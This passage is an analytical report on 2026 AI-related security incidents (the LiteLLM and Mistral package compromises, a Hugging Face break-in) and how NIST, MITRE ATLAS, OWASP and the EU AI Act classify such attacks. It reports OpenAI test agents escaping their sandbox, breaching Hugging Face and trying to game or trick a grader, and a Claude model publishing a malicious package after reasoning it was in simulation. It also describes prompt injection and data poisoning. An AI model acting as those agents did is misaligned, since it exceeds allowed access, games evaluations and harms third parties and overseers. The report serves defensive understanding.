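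A bug in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started a second Python process, which read the startup file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. This crashed the computer of Callum McMahon at FutureSearch. He hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM, but a plugin in his code editor depended on it and had fetched the newest version. He traced the crash to the startup file and reported it. Someone then used the owner's account to close the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam, which led FutureSearch to suspect that the attackers also controlled the maintainers' accounts.

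### How long, and how many

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI says that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is much more credible because PyPI operates the index and received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before that report. LiteLLM also warns everyone who installed the package up to 16:00. The files had been deleted by then, but PyPI had blocked downloads almost three hours earlier.

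The download counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. In *LiteLLM Hack*, Willison (2026) cited Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads, which assumed a 46-minute window. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. The counts are compatible, since the first works out to roughly 1,000 downloads a minute and the second to 780.

As with the Cline release, neither figure is a count of infected computers, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never loaded the server. The best evidence of theft came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack. It linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A company's domain can appear in stolen data because a supplier had a login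 there, so these companies didn't necessarily run the malware. I'd take the archive as good evidence that the harm was widespread, though not of how many machines were infected.

### A library full of keys

The attackers wanted the credentials stored around the models and did not touch the models themselves. Suppose the insurance company's engineers use LiteLLM so that the assistant can send hard questions to a commercial model and easy ones to their own. LiteLLM then needs a key for each provider, and it often runs on a server that also holds the password to the customer database. A malicious release of LiteLLM collects keys to many providers from thousands of customers who install it themselves, whereas someone breaking into one AI provider would have to get past its security staff and would get only that company's keys.

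Stolen AI keys are also easy to use. Storm-2139 had already built a business on stolen Azure keys. Attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time in October 2026 and stole Amazon credentials. About four and a half hours after the theft, they began testing the credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

Many victims would not have known they were exposed. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

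### Mini Shai-Hulud and the limits of signing

An attack in May 2026, called Mini Shai-Hulud, hit far more packages. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on May 11 researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of over 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the French company Mistral AI's Python library. The malware in version 2.4.6 ran as soon as a program loaded the library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use that library.

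PyPI explained in April how an attack on one established package can lead to attacks on others. Malware in the first package steals publishing credentials from a developer who installs it, and the attackers use those credentials to infect the packages that developer maintains. The attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM in this way.

A provenance attestation, a signed record of which source repository and build system produced a package, is meant to stop this kind of attack. TeamPCP uploaded its versions of LiteLLM from outside the build pipeline, so they could not have carried a valid attestation from it. If LiteLLM had been publishing attestations and customers had refused packages without one, the March attack would have failed. Attestations do not stop attackers who get their code into the legitimate build system, because the system will sign the infected package like any other.

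That is what happened in October. LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline after March, with signed releases and much stricter controls, yet on October 21 the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. The trouble had started on May 27, when someone put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service in a public repository. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) recounts from LiteLLM's analysis that the team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On October 10 an attacker used it to reach the service, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's repositories. With that access the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers. (Early reports had the tokens coming from log files, but LiteLLM has since said that some of its first updates were wrong.)

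A release normally needed approval from an account tied to one laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes how a changed build script fetched the code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. As in March, the official source code was clean, this time for version 1.107.0.

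A valid signature proves that a particular system produced a file, but not that the people in charge of that system wanted it produced. But the build records behind the signature can still be useful. The security company Socket found that the records for LiteLLM's container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) named the false repository as the source, so a customer's software could have rejected the image if it had compared that name with the expected one, letter by letter. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, which gives attackers one less thing to steal, but the October attacker hadn't needed to steal the key.

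### Which defences would have worked

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning exact versions | Would have kept the malicious Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline, and did protect customers who pinned | Protected customers who had pinned an older version |
| Waiting three days to update | Would have stopped both steps | Would have protected customers |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have stopped the upload | In place, and failed |
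| Isolated build steps | Would probably have stopped the theft | In place, and failed |

Pinning a package means installing one named version until someone changes it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image in March were safe because the image pinned its packages. In October the attacker replaced the image, so customers who requested the "latest" version got the malware. Mistral customers who had pinned an earlier version were also safe in May.

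Pinning a version by name doesn't guarantee that its code stays the same, as the 76 moved tags at Trivy showed. PyPI therefore recommends lock files, which record a checksum of every package, and, for code on GitHub, a commit hash, which identifies the exact content. Pinning also only postpones the risk, because engineers eventually have to move to a new version, which could be compromised.

PyPI suggests guarding against newly published malicious versions by telling the installer to ignore any version less than three days old. Trivy's malicious release was available for about three hours, and the March versions of LiteLLM for two and a half. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to block telnyx, another package compromised in the same campaign, and under two hours to block LiteLLM 1.107.0. A three-day delay would have been long enough in all four cases. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM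 installations take the newest version, so many could benefit from a delay.

But delaying installation helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. In March, the first person to raise the alarm was a user whose computer crashed because of a bug in the malware, and better-written malware might have gone undetected for longer. Researchers can scan new packages without installing them on a working machine, so I don't expect delays to stop working if everyone waits. The more immediate drawback is that security fixes also arrive late, though two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt them from the delay.

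The other two measures are for publishers. The first is PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces a permanent token with a short-lived one that the build system requests for each release. Such a token stolen on March 19 would have expired by March 24. The second is to isolate the publishing step, because the malicious scanner might still have requested a new token if it ran in the same environment. LiteLLM now runs its tests and security scans separately from the publishing step, so a malicious scanner should not have access to publishing credentials.

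Neither measure helped in October, because the attacker had taken over the accounts that controlled the pipeline. The short-lived credentials protected the last step, but the master key that led to those accounts had been public for four and a half months. Aqua made much the same mistake in March, when it did not fully replace its credentials. Revoking leaked keys immediately would have prevented the October attack and perhaps the March one.

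Customers can isolate LiteLLM as they would a downloaded model, but this only partly protects them. The insurance company's keys for its AI providers would still have to be on the isolated server, since LiteLLM can't work without them. The company can set a spending limit on each key and replace all the keys quickly if another release turns out to be malicious.

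## A breached hosting platform: Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face hosts more than three million public model repositories. Someone who could change the files on its servers wouldn't need to imitate a well-known developer or steal a publisher's credentials, as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on the platform's processing servers, then spread into several internal systems.

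Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the break-in to AI agents but did not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing its models' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and the agents had escaped the closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software they were allowed to use.

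### From an uploaded dataset to running code

Visitors to Hugging Face can look at the first rows of a dataset without downloading it. To show those rows, servers called workers have to open files that strangers have uploaded. Hugging Face also has to open such files to search datasets and scan models for malware, so without doing this it could offer little more than storage. But every file format needs software to interpret it, and anyone with an account can upload a file designed to exploit a mistake in that software.

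The agents first used a scientific data format that lets a file point to another file for some of its data. Their dataset pointed to a file on the worker. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, a worker opened the dataset, read its own settings and returned them as if they were rows of data. The settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents also found a weakness in how workers handled a dataset's configuration, the settings for loading the data. The configuration included a template, which the software filled in by evaluating expressions the uploader had written. Hugging Face's workers lacked the restrictions that llama.cpp places on chat templates, so an expression could run operating system commands. The first command ran at 16:07 the same day, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

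Hugging Face's disclosure describes both weaknesses as code-execution paths, and the company had not changed that wording by November. Its more precise technical timeline of July 27, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, shows that the data-format trick only returned the contents of files. OpenAI's report gives the same account. Repairs therefore have to do more than stop workers from running uploaded code, because a worker that never ran any would still have exposed its credentials.

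### Stolen credentials

Once they could run commands, the agents installed a small control program on the workers. It fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded the results there. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would probably not have stopped this, because the workers were exchanging files with their own platform.

The agents then used credentials from the workers to reach other systems. They gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They used a stolen credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that run software together) to list about 54 further destinations. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one worker to having high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging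 Face's messaging service. Late on July 12, they connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network and used it to download source code that outsiders normally can't reach.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents reached | What they are known to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing workers | Ran code on 41 | Installed a control program |
| Connected clusters | Administrator-level access to one | Created a highly privileged container in another |
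| Source code | Downloaded four private repositories | Drafted one change, which never reached production |
| Customer content | Five datasets that seem related to hacking tests | Nothing reported |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from noze, counts 7,677 of them on July 11 and almost 5,000 on the two days before, when the agents were still preparing their attack from elsewhere. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path.

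Many agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face's timeline refers to a single "agent". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days in total. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and describe those tools as often unreliable, so the numbers are approximate.

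### No sign of altered models

Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had verified as clean. Comparing a limited number of packages with known good copies is much easier than checking millions of repositories that other people update every day.

The agents did put commands and stolen data into public datasets, so the finding presumably means that they left other users' content alone. Neither Hugging Face's July timeline nor OpenAI's August report contradicts it. Hugging Face also had better evidence than most victims of a break-in, because it obtained some of the attackers' own logs and could match them with the platform's records. METR studied the agents' behaviour, not Hugging Face's servers, so its investigation is not evidence for or against the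 finding.

The agents had little reason to alter a model. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the required answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never installed a check for cheating, so the agents could have passed the test without attacking anyone.

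METR's account of the motive seems more convincing because it draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have in full. Under either account, the finding that no models changed is good news for people who downloaded models in July, but it is weak evidence that the platform's defences would have stopped someone who wanted to change models. The agents edited a private source code repository and started its automated tests before the draft was closed, so they could write to at least some internal systems.

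### What an altered model could have done

If an intruder had replaced the weights of a popular model on its genuine page, the insurance company's engineers could have started from the developer's own website, checked the account name and still downloaded the altered file. That file could have been a pickle file that ran the intruder's code, or its weights could have contained a backdoor. The people behind the fake privacy filter had to inflate its popularity, but a genuine model already has users for an intruder to reach.

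A checksum on the same page would be little help, since someone who can replace the file may be able to replace the checksum too. The engineers would be safer if they compared the download with a checksum they had recorded earlier, or checked a signature made with a key that the developer keeps off the platform. Unlike the recorded checksum, a signature also protects customers who don't already have a good copy, provided that the developer signs its models and the customer gets the public key from outside the platform.

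The agents tried a similar substitution inside OpenAI, though OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. They made an internal software store save their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so programs that later requested the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no sign that any other program had fetched the agents' image.

### AI agents as attackers

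The break-in attracted attention because AI agents carried it out, but the attack itself was conventional. Elastic, a company that sells security software, calls the path "familiar": a worker gave away files and then ran hostile code, and the attackers used stolen credentials to move to other machines. A blog post, trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, likewise treats the flaw in dataset processing as the main fact about the case. (RCE is remote code execution, which means running code on someone else's computer.)

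A human intruder could have uploaded the same dataset and stolen the same credentials, and Hugging Face would have had to make the same repairs. The class of an attack therefore depends on its target, not on who or what carries it out. HiddenLayer's definition of a supply-chain attack covers the compromise of a trusted vendor, so it includes this case. A stricter definition, which requires the attack to reach a victim through something the victim trusts, would exclude this break-in because it did not reach Hugging Face's customers.

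OpenAI found that the same agents sometimes printed text meant to trick the automatic grader into accepting an answer they had got by cheating. If the grader is a language model, this is an attack on a generative system, a different kind of target from Hugging Face's platform, although the agents had the same aim in both cases.

Anthropic found a clearer supply-chain attack when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5's task was to attack a fictional company whose setup instructions named a Python package that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model's written reasoning included a statement that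 publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, followed by the conclusion that the model was still in a simulation.

The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner that a security company uses to check new packages for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Some of the other 14 may also have been scanners, since few people would have had reason to install such a new package. The AI Incident Database notes that Anthropic did not disclose the date.

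Like the torchtriton attack, this one relied on people and programs trusting a name in a public index. The scanner also had the same weakness as Hugging Face's workers, because it was designed to run strangers' files and had access to valuable credentials.

Legal responsibility may depend much more on the attacker. Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the internet in 1988. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, since OpenAI did not direct its agents to attack Hugging Face.

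### Repairs and remaining weaknesses

Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened its rules on what can run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own servers, and says this reduced days of analysis to hours. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Smaller companies may struggle to find the hardware to run one.

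OpenAI shut down the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack and restricted network access from its research systems. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines, and it has expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra alarms, because staff had already investigated an alert about ExploitGym agents on June 27 and decided not to stop the test.

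These changes make another attack by OpenAI's agents less likely, but they don't protect Hugging Face from other attackers, and its workers still have to open strangers' files. In a single day the agents found a third weakness, which made a worker return a small piece of its memory, so there are probably more weaknesses.

It is safer to assume that someone will take over a worker and to leave little on it to steal. This worked in one part of the attack. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, took temporary credentials from a worker, but they gave access only to information about that machine and its software. When the agent tried to read other secrets, the system denied it access. Other agents had found more powerful credentials elsewhere, so the limit did not protect the platform as a whole.

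Hugging Face can replace stolen passwords, but anyone who obtained a copy of the source code could still search it for further flaws. Neither company has reported that the code reached anyone else.

Some accounts were exposed before the break-in began. On July 10 an agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset, all with write access to Hugging Face. The agents could presumably have used them to change some of those users' models without taking over a worker. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution, but this doesn't prevent users from accidentally publishing new ones.

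## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify these attacks

NIST's taxonomy has no entry for the July break-in at Hugging Face. MITRE's catalogue can be used to describe it as ordinary hacking, and under OWASP's lists, it could count as a supply-chain risk or as the work of rogue agents. The classifications differ because each organisation has a different purpose. NIST wants researchers to use the same words for attacks on models. MITRE helps defenders follow an intrusion step by step. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write security guidance, tells software developers which risks to deal with first.

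### The 2006 taxonomy

Many of NIST's categories go back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), in which Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described attacks on learning systems along three axes: influence, specificity and security violation. Influence separates causative attacks, which change what the system learns, from exploratory attacks, which only probe or exploit the finished system. Specificity separates attacks on particular inputs from indiscriminate ones. The security violation can be to integrity, when an attack gets something harmful past the system, or to availability, when an attack causes so many errors that people can no longer use the system.

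Training the insurance company's phishing filter to accept a particular fraudulent email is a causative, targeted attack on integrity. Setting off false alarms with harmless messages until staff switch the filter off is an exploratory, indiscriminate attack on availability.

The scheme did not cover theft of a model or its training data, and members of the same group later added privacy as another kind of violation. NIST's taxonomy replaces influence with the stage of the life cycle at which an attack happens, and treats the violations as the attacker's goals. Specificity appears mainly in the names of attacks, such as targeted poisoning.

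### NIST

NIST drafted an early version of its taxonomy in 2019 and replaced it with a new series in 2023. It planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on one page of its index of attacks and left the correction for a future update.

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. EchoLeak was an attack on a generative system already in use, meant to compromise privacy. The attacker needed what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change something the model will read. Aim's researchers presumably had no access to the model's internals, so this was a black-box attack.

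The index groups attacks by goal, so a technique that serves several goals appears several times. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under availability, integrity and privacy. Suppose someone emails hidden instructions to the insurance company. The attack violates availability if the instructions make the assistant carry out a long, pointless task before each answer, integrity if they make it summarise a claim wrongly, and privacy if they make it forward a customer's file. Direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under these three goals and also under misuse.

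NIST's numbering follows no single rule, so counting the identifiers is a poor way to count attacks. Indirect prompt injection has the same number under every goal, but model poisoning has three: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply-chain attacks. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, appears in NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI but has no number.

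Some cases also fit more than one goal. For generative models, the index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy. But the backdoor from 250 documents made models write nonsense when a prompt contained the trigger, so availability seems to describe it at least as well. The broader entry for data poisoning (NISTAML.013), which is listed under both availability and integrity, would cover it.

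Copying a model counts as a privacy compromise even if it reveals nothing about any person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where other security specialists say "confidentiality".

NIST's heading for supply-chain attacks covers much less than HiddenLayer's class of the same name. Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so this heading covers only poisoned data and poisoned models. They leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, which puts the LiteLLM compromise and the Hugging Face break-in outside NIST's scope. They do acknowledge that AI systems inherit the usual risks of third-party software, and they recommend securing libraries, networks and storage as well as models.

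Malicious model files are harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues mention suppliers who add malicious code to a model in their description of model poisoning, and this could cover a pickle file that opens a reverse shell. But such a file doesn't exploit anything the model has learned. The statistical test seems the better guide, because NIST uses it to define the whole field.

### MITRE ATLAS

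MITRE launched ATLAS in 2021 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders break into computer networks. Both consist of tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one point in an intrusion, such as getting in or getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics in ATLAS. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, and the other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

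EchoLeak combined several bypasses, which Reddy and Gujral describe in their case study. In ATLAS's terms the attack might look like this:

| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an email that Copilot will retrieve for many different questions | Resource development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| Words it so that Microsoft's classifier lets it through | Defense evasion | Evade AI Model |
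| Gets it into a mailbox that Copilot searches | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| Makes Copilot follow the instructions when an employee asks a question | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Makes Copilot pick out sensitive material | Collection | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases |
| Gets the material out through the address of an image | Exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering |

MITRE might divide the steps differently, but a breakdown like this is more useful to a defender than NIST's single entry for indirect prompt injection, because each row is a step where Microsoft could have stopped the attack. Unlike the name "prompt injection", it also shows that the attacker had to evade a classifier, as Skylight Cyber did with Cylance.

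A similar table for the LiteLLM attack would contain very little about AI. The attackers stole publishing credentials, uploaded a malicious package, collected passwords and installed a backdoor, all of which ATT&CK already covers.

ATLAS also covers an attacker's preparations. A copy of its data kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, lists disguises among the things an attacker may acquire, which would include the wigs in the ID.me fraud.

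Since September 2025 the data have included a maturity label for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users of the website can filter techniques by label, which helps a company that has time to prepare for only some of them.

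The labels describe techniques, however, and can mislead someone who applies them to a particular case. EchoLeak stole data only in Aim's own tests, so on its own it supports only "demonstrated". If one criminal used indirect prompt injection against another product, the technique would become "realized". The "realized" label also doesn't distinguish techniques that criminals have used once from those they use every day. A technique can also stay at "demonstrated" because no victim has noticed an attack.

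ATLAS has grown quickly. At its launch, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies under 15 tactics. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0, which Inside Job's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) dates to February 2026. The current numbers are probably higher, because MITRE has since moved to monthly releases.

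This growth is weak evidence that attackers are inventing new methods at the same rate. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of the increase may have come from more people writing entries, although they also had more to write about once companies began giving AI agents access to their systems.

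### OWASP

OWASP (2026) publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use large language models, and released the current edition in August. Hundreds of specialists vote on the ranking. For this edition, the project also compared the vote with incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the records for one-quarter.

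According to ReversingLabs, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project collected 7,714 incidents and used classifiers to sort them, which left 6,639 (about 86%) with enough detail to use.

Prompt injection came first in the vote, and first in the final list. On the incident records alone, it would not have made the top ten. Invicti doesn't give the formula, but a weighted average of the two rankings can't have produced this result. With first place in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, prompt injection would have averaged

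0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If OWASP had averaged the ranks from the vote and the records, a risk that came second in both would have averaged 2 and placed above prompt injection. Invicti says the vote and the records fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which is second in the final list. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, such as the scores behind them, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

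One argument for such an allowance is OWASP's explanation of the low count, a "defense effect" in which companies work hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. This is plausible but hard to test, because there would also be few records if attackers rarely tried prompt injection. The databases would also miss injections that nobody noticed, and might classify one that leaked a customer's data as disclosure. Invicti goes further and concludes that the defences are working, but the low count isn't enough to show that.

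Misinformation had the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. A language model can give a confident wrong answer without any attacker, and OWASP includes misinformation because developers have to deal with it either way. NIST leaves such failures out of its taxonomy.

OWASP's list also mixes different kinds of entry. Prompt injection is a method of attack, improper output handling is a weakness in the software around the model, and sensitive information disclosure is a harm to the victim. A single incident can therefore fall under all three, as EchoLeak does. The 2026 entry on output handling now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer, which is how EchoLeak's data would have left the browser.

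OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. According to Invicti, the first list is for models that serve as components in an application, and the second is for models that act, with tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The agent list includes goal hijacking (ASI01), supply-chain flaws (ASI04), poisoned memory (ASI06) and rogue agents (ASI10). OWASP says neither list covers everything on its own. The developers of the insurance company's assistant would need both, because it answers questions but can also look up customers.

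### The eight cases in the catalogues

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents on managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The placements below follow the wording of the entries, and another reader could defend a different choice in several cases.

| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading malware and phishing detectors | Evasion (NISTAML.022), black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | None |
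| Backdoor from 250 documents | Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) |
| Copying a model through its interface | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026), loosely |
| Storm-2139's forbidden images | Prompt Injection, as misuse (NISTAML.018) | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) |
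| EchoLeak | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026), Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| Malicious model files | None, unless the weights are poisoned (NISTAML.051) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) |
| LiteLLM | None | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) |
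| Hugging Face break-in | None | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026), Rogue Agents (ASI10) |

ATLAS has an entry for every case, largely because it borrowed so much from ATT&CK. OWASP has none for Cylance, whose detector wasn't a language model. A company that relied only on OWASP's lists could protect its assistant well but overlook its phishing filter.

Copying a model does not fit well into OWASP's current list. The 2023 edition had a separate entry for model theft, but the 2025 edition moved it into the entry on unbounded consumption, which is mainly about attackers running up large bills. Anthropic's complaint about distillation, by contrast, was mainly that competitors had taken Claude's abilities.

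OWASP's unbounded consumption category describes Storm-2139 better, because it now includes stolen credentials as one way to make a victim pay for expensive computation. It covers the harm to Microsoft's customers but not to the people in the pictures. NIST's misuse category comes closer to covering the harm to those people, although NIST treats the stolen keys as a traditional cybersecurity problem.

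In the Hugging Face break-in, the two OWASP entries apply to different companies. One applies to Hugging Face's customers, who depended on a supplier that intruders had broken into. The other applies to OpenAI, whose agents did more than it had permitted.

### Attack types in the EU AI Act

Legislators have begun to use this vocabulary too. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that set life insurance prices, to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protective measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning through pre-trained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

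Researchers can classify EchoLeak under three headings without harm, but a regulator has to decide whether a company had a duty to prevent the attack, and the company has to be able to work that out beforehand. Article 15 doesn't mention prompt injection. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake", and a lawyer could argue that a model makes a mistake when it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Another could reply that the model followed the text correctly and that the developer made the mistake by letting it read a stranger's email alongside confidential files. The general duty to withstand exploitation probably covers the attack either way. It probably also covers attacks through a compromised library like LiteLLM, which Article 15 doesn't list either.

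The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may be harder to apply. It covers Storm-2139's users, who used stolen keys, but an employee who jailbreaks the company's own assistant has permission to use it and may not be a third party. "Model flaws" has a different problem, because a flaw isn't an attack and almost any error could count as a flaw.

NIST's definitions can help with such arguments but can't settle them. Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy sets no legal standard, and they offer its definitions as a starting point, not a complete list. A contract that borrows from any of these catalogues also needs to name the edition. Claw Times reports that intruders used Claude to automate their work in an attack on Mexican government agencies, and that OWASP filed the attack partly under LLM06. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 list, but since August 2026 it has meant unbounded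 consumption.

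## What separates the three classes and where they overlap

HiddenLayer's scheme has three classes, while MITRE's catalogue had 84 techniques by February 2026. Three classes are easier to remember, but they are useful only if people can tell which class an attack belongs to.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | What the attacker altered | Needs learned behaviour? | Access needed | Victims | Main repair |
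|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading detectors | A file or web page | Yes | A copy of the model, or only its verdicts | People the detector protects | Retrain the model, add other detectors |
| 250 poisoned documents | Training data | Yes | A way to get text into the training set | None (an experiment) | Filter the data, train further |
| Copying a model | Nothing | Yes | Customer accounts | The model's developer | Check accounts, restrict answers |
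| Storm-2139 | Requests to an image generator | Partly | Stolen customer keys | People in the pictures, owners of the keys | Replace the keys, improve the filters |
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot read | Yes | An employee's email address | None known | Limit what Copilot can combine and send |
| Malicious model files | Scripts, loading instructions or templates | Usually not | A Hugging Face account | People who ran the code | Safer formats, isolation |
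| LiteLLM | A published package | No | Stolen publishing credentials | Companies that installed it | Pin versions, revoke leaked keys |
| Hugging Face break-in | A dataset, then internal systems | No | An ordinary account, then stolen credentials | Hugging Face | Fix the workers, keep credentials off them |

Learned behaviour is what a model picked up in training, as opposed to rules a programmer wrote. An attack depends on it if replacing the model with a different one could make the attack fail. The malware in LiteLLM would have stolen the same passwords whatever models its victims used. EchoLeak, however, would have failed against a model that ignored instructions in emails.

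This test separates the supply-chain cases from the others fairly well. The main exception is timdedid's chat template, which worked only if the model followed the instruction hidden in it. Storm-2139 is a mixed case. A stolen key works regardless of what the model has learned, but getting a forbidden description past a filter depends on the filter's training.

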